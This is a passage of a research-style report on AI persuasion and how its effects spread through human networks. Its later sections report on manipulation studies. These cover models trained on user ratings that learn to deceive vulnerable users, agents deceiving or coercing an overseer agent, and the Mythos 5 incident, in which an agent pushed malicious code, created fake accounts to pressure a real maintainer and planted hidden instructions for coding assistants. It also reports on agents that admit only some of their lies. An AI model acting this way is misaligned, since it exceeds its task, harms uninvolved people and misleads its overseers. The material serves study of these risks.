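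The researchers' explanation is that people keep up friendships by going to places like a tea shop without planning whom to meet. If borrowers need their neighbours' money less and come less often, everyone else has less reason to go. Two people who never considered a loan then stop running into each other. This would also explain why people in Karnataka lost ties based on advice as well as money.

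The lost ties probably made unlikely borrowers more vulnerable. When such a household's income fell by 100 rupees, its non-food spending fell by about 6 rupees in Hyderabad's late-entry neighbourhoods and by about 13 in the early-entry ones. Banerjee and colleagues argue that any verdict on microfinance should count these losses, but they don't conclude that it is bad overall.

By inference, an AI agent could weaken ties in a similar way if everyone in the invented town started going to it for advice, because residents would have one less reason to talk to the hairdresser or to each other. An agent scored on average household income would miss the kind of damage seen in Hyderabad, where people unlikely to borrow earned about as much as before and were worse off only when their income fell.

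### More pamphlets, less talk

In November 2016, India's government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86 per cent of the currency by value, would stop being legal tender. It then changed the rules more than 50 times in seven weeks. *When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) tested how to spread the official rules in 225 villages in Odisha.

The researchers gave a pamphlet either to every household in the part of the village they studied or to five households there that residents had named as good at explaining and spreading information. In some villages they also told everyone which households had received it, while in others recipients didn't know whether anyone else had a copy.

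Three days later, the researchers asked residents how many people they had discussed the subject with and tested their knowledge of the rules. They also offered them a choice between an old 500-rupee note and a promise of 200 rupees, in cash or lentils, a few days later. The old note was the better choice because residents still had time to deposit it at a bank.

| Who received the pamphlet | Did everyone know who had it? | People each resident talked to | Knowledge score | Chose the 500-rupee note |
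|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five households | No | 0.63 | 56.6% | 5.9% |
| Five households | Yes | 1.27 | 59.7% | 10.7% |
| Every household | No | 1.34 | 59.4% | 12.7% |
| Every household | Yes | 0.49 | 57.5% | 6.6% |

(The first row gives averages, and the others add the estimated effects to them.)

When everyone knew who had the pamphlet, giving it to every household instead of five cut the number of people each resident talked to by 61 per cent ($p = 0.025$). Residents also seemed to know less and make worse choices, although those differences are less certain ($p = 0.057$ and $p = 0.10$).

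The researchers attribute this to embarrassment. Anyone can ask about the pamphlet without looking foolish if only five other households have it, but once everyone knows that everyone has a copy, asking suggests that you didn't understand it. In a separate survey of 102 people in Karnataka, 85 per cent said they had held back from asking about the policy for fear of being judged. Embarrassment would also explain why telling people that everyone had a copy clearly reduced conversation when the pamphlet contained two facts, which anyone might be expected to understand, but had no clear effect when it contained 24.

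In theory, a few more random seeds can replace careful targeting, but only if adding seeds doesn't change how likely people are to pass a message on. In Odisha, informing more people openly seems to have made each of them less willing to talk. If so, adding a seed can reduce the total amount of conversation. More seeds did help when people didn't know who else had the pamphlet. In that case, giving it to everyone more than doubled the number of people each resident talked to.

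The trial has a mixed lesson for an agent that wants to be open about its actions. Naming five seeds publicly worked about as well as quietly contacting everyone, so openness need not make the agent less effective. But an agent that has already written to everyone may do better by hiding that fact. And an agent scored only on average knowledge might see that telling everyone openly did slightly better than telling five households privately, but miss that people were afraid to ask questions.

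### Opinions that changed after the visit

Even when a programme works as planned on the day, conversations afterwards can change the result. In *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees*, Larson and Lewis (2024) studied this in four villages in north-western Uganda, which hosts many refugees from South Sudan. Each village had about 100 to 150 households, according to a summary of the study. Interviewers visited a random half of the households, told them about a refugee's life and discussed it with them without judging their answers. About two weeks later, the researchers surveyed every household again.

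Planners would usually expect the effect of such a visit either to last or to fade. Larson and Lewis set out a model that also allows for influence from other people. A person's later attitude is

$$y_{\text{later}} = (1 - w_e - w_n)\,y_{\text{after}} + w_e\,y_{\text{before}} + w_n\,y_{\text{network}}$$

where $y_{\text{before}}$ and $y_{\text{after}}$ are the person's attitudes just before and after the visit, and $y_{\text{network}}$ is the attitude that the person's contacts encourage. The weights $w_e$ and $w_n$ measure the pull of the person's usual surroundings and of those contacts.

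Suppose a farmer's warmth towards refugees rises from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale after the visit. If contacts have no influence, then $w_n = 0$ and the later score lies between 40 and 60. But if the farmer's friends encourage a score of 10, with $w_e = 0.2$ and $w_n = 0.6$, the later score is $0.2 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 10 = 26$, which is lower than before the visit.

In the four villages, people who received a visit became warmer towards refugees on average, then lost some of that warmth. People who received no visit also became warmer, and both groups moved towards the attitudes of their contacts. A few people had reacted badly to the visit, and their hostility seemed to spread to people near them in the network.

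In *Networks shape political attitude change*, Larson and Lewis (2026) repeated the experiment in 16 villages. The visits again made attitudes toward refugees warmer on average. Two to three weeks later, attitudes had changed substantially further, even among people who had never been visited. People closer in the network to someone who had reacted strongly, whether for or against refugees, tended to move in that person's direction.

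The researchers didn't choose at random who would react strongly, and friends often resemble each other, so influence might not explain all of this pattern. But closeness to a strong reactor predicted people's later changes and not their immediate responses, as we would expect if the changes came from conversations in the meantime.

The visits succeeded on average, so this case is more a warning than a failure. Detecting the later changes required a map of each village's network and a second survey that included people who had received no visit. If an agent were scored on the average attitude just after its conversations, the score would not reflect those changes, including the people who turned against refugees because a neighbour had.

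### How common is harm?

These cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they don't show how often network interventions do harm. The average results of related programmes are more encouraging. *Peer Education and Peer Counselling for Health and Well-Being*, a review of reviews, summarises a meta-analysis of 17 randomised trials of peer-led programmes to prevent smoking, drinking or drug use. In the tobacco trials, which covered 13,706 young people in 220 schools, the odds of smoking were 22 per cent lower with a peer-led programme ($p = 0.040$). If 20 per cent of pupils would otherwise have smoked, a reduction of that size would bring the share down to about 16 per cent.

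A prevention programme can also improve the network. PROSPER, a large American trial, reduced teenagers' drug use until at least the final year of high school. It also changed friendships in ways that reduced the potential for peers to encourage drug use, according to Penn State's *Friendship networks and emergence of substance use*. The health education that Airoldi and Christakis tested in Honduras benefited people outside the households that received it.

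This evidence doesn't show how often network interventions cause harm, because an average benefit can hide harm to some people. A meta-analysis of average effects would count Valente's peer-led drug course as a success and the Air Force experiment as having no effect. A review could estimate how common harm is only if the original trials reported results for people in different network positions and for people the programme never contacted. It would also need to account for the possibility that journals favour surprising failures, or that organisations don't publish their own failures.

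Serious harm may therefore be rare in programmes run by people, but the average results can't establish that. The risk from AI agents is even harder to estimate. A teacher in Valente's trial might have noticed that a discussion was making drugs sound exciting. An agent trying to lower average drug use wouldn't get that warning unless someone had told it to ask about each student's friends.

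## How far can AI agents move people, and does the effect spread?

In the field trials described so far, humans did the persuading. Researchers have since measured how much AI systems change the views of people who talk to them. Far fewer have checked whether those changes spread to other people.

### A simple multiplier

The direct effect is the change in people who talk to the AI agent. The onward effect is the spillover to people who never talk to it. Suppose each unit of change in one person causes $R$ further units among that person's contacts, added together. A direct effect of $D$ then causes $RD$ among the contacts, $R^2D$ among the contacts' contacts, and so on. If $R$ is at least 0 but below 1, the total is

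$$D + RD + R^2D + \dots = \frac{D}{1-R}$$

In the experiment described next, eight weeks of covert persuasion had a direct effect of 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) With an illustrative $R$ of 0.3, the total effect would be $0.034/0.7$, or about 0.049. About 0.015 of that would be the effect on other people, mostly direct contacts.

When $R$ is modest, spread through contacts can't make a small direct effect large. One open conversation in the same experiment had an effect of 0.36. For the covert effect to grow that large through contacts, $R$ would have to be about 0.91.

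The formula assumes that $R$ is constant. In a complex contagion, $R$ would start near zero and rise as more of a person's contacts changed their minds. $R$ is negative when spillovers are negative.

### Eight weeks of hints or one open conversation

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a subtler attempt could change people's views. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

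For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against 1,422 participants' views of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs or taxes, the chatbot could add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and 632 of them were due to have one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

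| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for \$1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is small partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never saw a mention.

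The hints were also weak. For people who received at least one argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views moved no further.

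The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it to a friend. Their reluctance to recommend it is the experiment's closest evidence on onward effects, and it suggests a disadvantage for an agent that depends on word of mouth. Velez and colleagues surveyed only the chatbot's users, so 0.034 is a direct effect. They cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. The duration of either effect is therefore unknown.

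A bolder chatbot might have had a larger effect, but users would have been more likely to notice. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them wary.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

The strong effect of the open conversation fits earlier research. The largest set of experiments appears in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent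 of the effect remained.

Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, whereas telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. An agent that reads a resident's e-mails before writing to them may therefore be little more persuasive, but it could still use the e-mails to decide whom to contact.

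More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. But false claims matter more in a network than in a survey. If the mayor's agent gives the hairdresser 22 claims about the vaccine, which was the average in the most persuasive conditions, six or seven may be wrong, and she could repeat any of them to her clients.

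Chatbots also aren't always more persuasive than older methods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a human-made campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

Most of this research measures opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures behaviour. In it, models tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that they were trying to persuade them. An agent scored on vaccinations would need people to act, and signing a petition is closer to that than changing an opinion.

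Survey experiments guarantee that the conversation takes place, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may not sustain such demanding discussions in ordinary life. The covert experiment supports their warning. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. An agent that can send e-mails can raise the subject itself, but it still needs people to reply.

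### Several AI voices at once

In the phone-coupon trial, two friends had far more than twice the influence of one. In experiments on groups of AI agents, the effect is similar at first but soon levels off.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues, such as self-driving cars, with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same however many agents there were. When the agents opposed the participant's view, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents had no more effect than three.

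Participants who faced more agents felt more pressure to agree, but they didn't report relying more on the agents' information. One said the five agents seemed like "a high school clique". This suggests people wanted to fit in with the group, even though they knew its members were software. Each condition had only about 30 people, and the difference appeared for only one of the two topics.

Agents can strengthen the view they argue against if people suspect them of coordinating. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents disagreed with them from the start, and least when one agent disagreed and two took their side. But when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often concluded that they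 were coordinating, and some held their original view more firmly. Every participant faced three agents, so the experiment can't show how much the second and third added.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, asked 480 people in Japan to discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. In three of the four conditions, an AI companion called Yuu joined as another target of persuasion. Yuu began sceptical, then either agreed with the persuader in the third exchange or stayed unconvinced. In some conditions, Yuu and the participant had a friendly chat beforehand.

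People who had chatted with Yuu moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu stayed unconvinced. Compared with the persuader alone, a friendly, persuaded Yuu added about 0.27 points, which is not statistically significant. An unconvinced Yuu reduced the effect by a statistically significant 0.36 points. The clearest result is therefore that an unconvinced companion makes people harder to persuade. This gives an agent scored only on the number of people persuaded a reason to keep sceptics out of the conversation.

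### Through the physician, but no further

The best evidence on whether effects spread comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when patients consult a medical chatbot before an appointment. They randomly assigned 117 physicians to an "exposed" group and 62 to an "unexposed" group. For a month, each online booking with an exposed physician had a 50% chance of including a link to the chatbot. Patients of unexposed physicians never received the link.

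Comparing patients with and without the link who saw the same physicians shows the direct effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing patients without the link who saw exposed physicians with those who saw unexposed physicians shows whether physicians changed how they treated everyone else.

The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Physicians' decisions shifted in the same direction. Offering patients a link to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from nearly 90 per cent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points. Patients used the chatbot before only 17 per cent of the visits for which they had the link. When they did use it, the estimated effect was 27 fewer prescriptions and 16 more tests per 100 visits.

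So the chatbot influenced physicians' decisions through their patients. Only the patients had talked to the chatbot, and the researchers hadn't told the physicians about the experiment. The effect was concentrated among physicians who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere.

The effect did not spread to patients without the link, who received about the same care from exposed physicians as from unexposed ones. The difference between the two groups of physicians disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

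This makes a large spillover unlikely, but it doesn't show that $R$ is zero. Patients had used the chatbot before only 998 of the 11,666 visits to exposed physicians, or about one in twelve. At 27 fewer prescriptions per 100 uses, the direct effect was roughly 270 fewer prescriptions. If $R$ had been 0.3, other patients would have received about 80 fewer. Spread over the 5,838 visits without a link, that would lower the prescribing rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences between physicians.

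The chatbot may also have weakened patients' trust in the physician, although nobody had designed it to do so. In a survey after the visit, 84.5 per cent of patients with the link said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with about 90 per cent of the others. Only 13 per cent of patients answered the survey, so this result is tentative.

The hospital's figures also suggest that an agent in the invented town would be limited mainly by how many people were willing to talk to it. Suppose an open conversation persuades 21 per cent of people to get vaccinated. This is generous, because it assumes that persuading someone to get vaccinated is as easy as changing their survey answer about basic income. If all 400 unvaccinated residents talked to the agent, 84 would get the vaccine, and an $R$ of 0.3 would bring the total to 120. If only 17 per cent were willing to talk,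 the agent would persuade about 14 directly, and the total would be about 20. Getting everyone to talk would therefore multiply the total by about six, while the onward effect multiplies it by only about 1.4.

### Groups that mix people and AI agents

The hospital chatbot stayed outside the group, but other experiments have put AI agents inside one. The earliest, which Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported in 2017 and 2020, placed very simple bots among human players. Later researchers cite the 2017 study for the idea that a little noise in a few bots' behaviour can help a group agree. If so, an agent might change how a group behaves without persuading anyone.

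Language models have their own habits of speech, and people can pick these up. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had players describe the same abstract shape in random pairs over 40 rounds, so that the group could gradually settle on common wording. Some players were AI agents that had not been told to persuade anyone. When agents made up an eighth of the group, players agreed slightly more than in a group of people alone. When agents made up a third, agreement fell by 23 per cent, and people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. In those groups, agents supplied 61 per cent of the words the group ended up with.

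When agents made up three quarters of the group, agreement recovered, but players settled on the agents' kind of words, such as "triangle" and "square", rather than words like "rabbit" and "sit", which mainly human groups had used. The groups were small, with 6 to 24 people in each condition. Everyone could also meet agents directly, so the experiment can't show how much people picked up from agents and how much from one another.

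In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one they thought the group would be most likely to accept, and rewrote it. An agent's wording could therefore reach people several positions away.

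The network that was half human and half AI ended with the least disagreement, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.45 for the all-human network, and the statements denying a link between red meat and disease had disappeared from it. But the researchers ran each of these two networks only once. They ran an all-AI version 21 times, and its scores typically varied by about 0.3 from one run to the next, which is more than the difference between the mixed and all-human networks. The method could measure onward effects if researchers repeated it often enough. Even then, it would show which statements survive retelling but not what people came to believe, because participants chose what they thought the group would accept.

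### The warning about swarms

All these experiments involved at most a few agents per person, and most of the agents weren't trying to spread anything. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider what an operator with thousands of them might do. The 22 authors include Christakis, who also co-led the Honduran health trial. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

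- keep lasting identities and memories;
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
- need little human oversight;
- can operate across several platforms.

Their central concern is "synthetic consensus", in which agents posing as unconnected citizens in many communities could make a fringe opinion look widely held. People who believed it might then repeat it to others. In terms of the multiplier, a swarm would raise the direct effect by adding voices and raise $R$ by making the opinion seem normal to people who hear it second-hand.

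The experiments with groups of agents give some support to the first part. Several agents can move people more than one can, at least until they start to sound coordinated. A swarm that varied its style would be harder to recognize as coordinated than the scripted agents in those chats. There is no comparable measurement for $R$, and the article says only that effects could "potentially" cascade beyond the people the agents contact.

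Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that may materialise, especially where platforms reward coordinated messages and prioritise engagement over authenticity. They also expect some counter-pressure, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on trusted news outlets.

Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used Twitter accounts run by people to influence Americans in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call the operation a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread distrust. They argue that human labour limited its speed and capacity to learn from experience, and that AI removes those limits.

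Whether that would have changed the outcome depends on why the campaign reached so few people. If its staff couldn't write or adapt posts quickly enough, AI would have helped a great deal. If most users ignored such accounts or never saw them, more posts might only have reached the same 1 per cent more often. The covert chatbot experiment points towards the second explanation, because the chatbot could keep replying indefinitely and still failed to raise its subject with 40 per cent of its targets. But that chatbot had to wait for an opening, whereas a swarm can start conversations and join communities.

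Real influence operations already use AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed at the software that collects training data for language models. If that works, chatbots could repeat its claims to people who never see the websites. None of these cases comes with an estimate of how many people changed their minds.

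## Would an agent manipulate intermediaries without being told to?

Someone who runs a propaganda swarm wants it to deceive people, but the mayor's office in the invented town only wants 800 residents vaccinated. If the office's agent lies to the school secretary anyway, the cause must be how a developer trained the agent, how the office scores it, or what happens when honest methods fail.

### What counts as manipulation

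Researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sorted the existing definitions by four elements:

- **Incentive.** The behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system reasons or plans about how the behaviour will serve its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
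- **Covertness.** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one proposal, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this means estimating how they would have changed anyway.

In the earlier example, the agent falsely tells the secretary that the head teacher has approved its notice. The agent has an incentive to lie, because the notice reaches 300 parents. The lie is covert, because the secretary doesn't know the approval is invented. The harm is less clear, since the parents receive accurate information and the secretary may never get into trouble.

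This case fits the definition used so far, covert or deceptive influence that its target would object to if they understood it. Influence can bypass people's judgement and still do good. For example, Carroll and colleagues point out that making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations. With this definition, we can ask whether the secretary would object without having to decide whether the campaign did her more good than harm.

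Some definitions of manipulation would not cover the lie. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them, but the agent may be open about wanting more vaccinations and lie only about the approval.

Intent is the hardest element to establish, because an agent can also make a false claim by misreading an e-mail. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change. If the school decides that only the head teacher may send notices, an agent that keeps telling the secretary about the approval was probably making a mistake. An agent that instead tells the head teacher that the school governors have approved the notice appears to be following a plan.

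### Why the score rewards control of the middle step

A causal influence diagram shows how an agent's choices affect its score. In the town, one arrow runs from the agent's message to the secretary's beliefs, another from those beliefs to her decision to send the notice, and a third from that decision to the number of vaccinations. A separate arrow runs directly from the agent's decision to hire a minibus to the number of vaccinations, because some residents only need a lift.

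*Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2021) says that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it can change its score by changing that thing. On the diagram, a path from the agent's decision to its score must pass through that thing. The secretary's beliefs lie on such a path, so the agent has an incentive to control them even though she is not part of how the score is defined.

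Suppose the notice would lead to 30 more vaccinations. The secretary sends it with probability 0.4 after an honest request and 0.9 after the false claim. The honest request therefore produces an expected $0.4 \times 30 = 12$ vaccinations, and the false claim $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. An agent that maximises $Y$, the share of the town that is vaccinated, chooses the false claim.

A penalty for lying may need to be very large to change that choice. If the office discovers one lie in ten, the penalty for each discovered lie must be equivalent to losing more than 150 vaccinations for the expected penalty to exceed the 15 extra vaccinations.

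Breaking the path removes the incentive to control the secretary's beliefs. The school could require the head teacher to send notices herself, so that the secretary's beliefs no longer matter, or the office could stop the agent from contacting the school. The narrower incentive to lie disappears even if the path remains, as long as an honest request works at least as well as a false one.

Carroll and colleagues add that systems with little power to influence people probably have little incentive to try, and that the incentive grows when influence takes little effort. Long time horizons also give a system more opportunities. For example, an agent with three months to reach its target can cultivate a gatekeeper gradually instead of relying on a single message.

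An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that an agent will do it, because the agent may never have discovered the tactic in training, or may have been trained not to use it. Language models can also manipulate without an incentive, because they learn from human writing that contains plenty of manipulation. The diagram therefore explains why manipulation might help an agent reach its goal, but finding out whether agents do it requires evidence from experiments and incidents.

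### Training on approval

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book something and others to talk through a personal problem. Models learned tactics such as claiming that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

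Spot checks can easily miss this behaviour. If an agent manipulates 2 per cent of the people it writes to, an auditor who reads 40 random conversations has a 45 per cent chance of seeing no manipulation. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful responses. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A milder version of the problem later affected real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

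Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. The training rewarded whatever the audience preferred. In the results they highlight, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the largest may have started from a low level. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

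Language models played the people in both experiments, and real people might be easier or harder to fool. The mayor's agent may also never train on vaccination figures, since the office would probably just write the target into its instructions. In that case, the experiments apply only if the agent's developer rewarded success on other tasks in a way that taught it to mislead people.

### Told to persuade, forbidden to lie

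Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested agents that were given goals in their instructions instead of through training. In three of their settings, one AI agent needed approval from another, an overseer that checked requests against a data protection policy, a code review policy or a research plan. Every request contained a reason to reject it. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer, and compared the results with those of agents that were not told to influence anyone.

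| Instruction | Increase in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 |
| Deceive | 31.2 |
| Coerce | 5.7 |

(Part of each increase comes from persistence, because agents with these instructions could keep trying after a rejection and the others could not.)

Agents instructed to persuade were also told not to make things up, yet 57 per cent of their runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 per cent when agents simply made their request. The lower figure is the experiment's closest measure of unprompted deception, though those conversations were also shorter and gave agents fewer chances to say something false.

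It seems the agents could have secured most of the approvals with honest arguments, so they had no clear need to lie. When Smith and colleagues excluded runs with false claims or other breaches of the instructions, the estimated effect of persuasion was 17.7 points, almost the same as before. However, the excluded runs may have differed in other ways.

In another setting, two AI agents worked side by side as researchers and shared a forum. One had a hidden goal of drawing its colleague into an unproductive line of research. The hidden goal raised the share of colleagues who changed direction by 21.4 percentage points on average. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to divert a copy of itself, but several other models had little or no detectable effect.

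Asking an agent whether it lied is an unreliable check. In runs where researchers told agents to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged 18 per cent of its false claims afterwards, while Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all of them.

Models also differed in how they responded when told to coerce the overseer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64 to 91 per cent of runs they also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person in the scenario.

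The experiment shows that telling an agent to persuade honestly is not enough to keep it honest. Because the researchers told these agents to exert influence, it can't show how often an agent would decide to do so by itself.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an agent pressured a real gatekeeper during a test unrelated to persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict its use in cyberattacks were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

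A mistake in the instructions ruled out the route the test's designers had intended, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. The model noticed that one machine in the network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It found a project it thought the machine downloaded software from. The project's developers had no connection with the test.

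The model submitted malicious code to the project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The maintainer was an intermediary because the model needed their approval to get its code onto the target machine. The model used the fake accounts to stage a small consensus, a tactic that works when people respond to reinforcement from several others. Nobody had asked the model to influence anyone. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, and this run was the worst of them.

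### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and often stated that they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, its deception would resemble bluffing in a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without an internet connection.

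Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue from there, and separately asked it whether an attack would cause harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

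The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found supported the belief that the maintainer was simulated, and this belief allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours completing tasks causes it. They call their evidence for that cause indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

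An office that plans to supervise its agent by questioning it could be misled, because the agent might correctly answer that inventing the head teacher's approval would be wrong and still invent it while working on the task.

### Lower rates in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

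| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These are rates of attempted attacks, and an attack doesn't always involve influencing a person. Creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer were separate stages in the evaluation, and some models delivered malicious code without trying to influence a reviewer.

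Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the reason is unclear. They may have become more trustworthy, or better at recognising when researchers are testing them. Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as intended in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often.

By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the company's two earlier models. But GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results were fabricated, and it might behave differently when it believes that real people are involved.

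When Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models held back, they mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an e-mail account. A low rate of misconduct is less reassuring when it depends on practical obstacles, because those can disappear.

### A blog post about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In an account quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes a surge of low-quality contributions from people using coding agents. The project responded by requiring a human who could show that they understood any new code.

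In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Willison judged that the account was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own autonomous agents.

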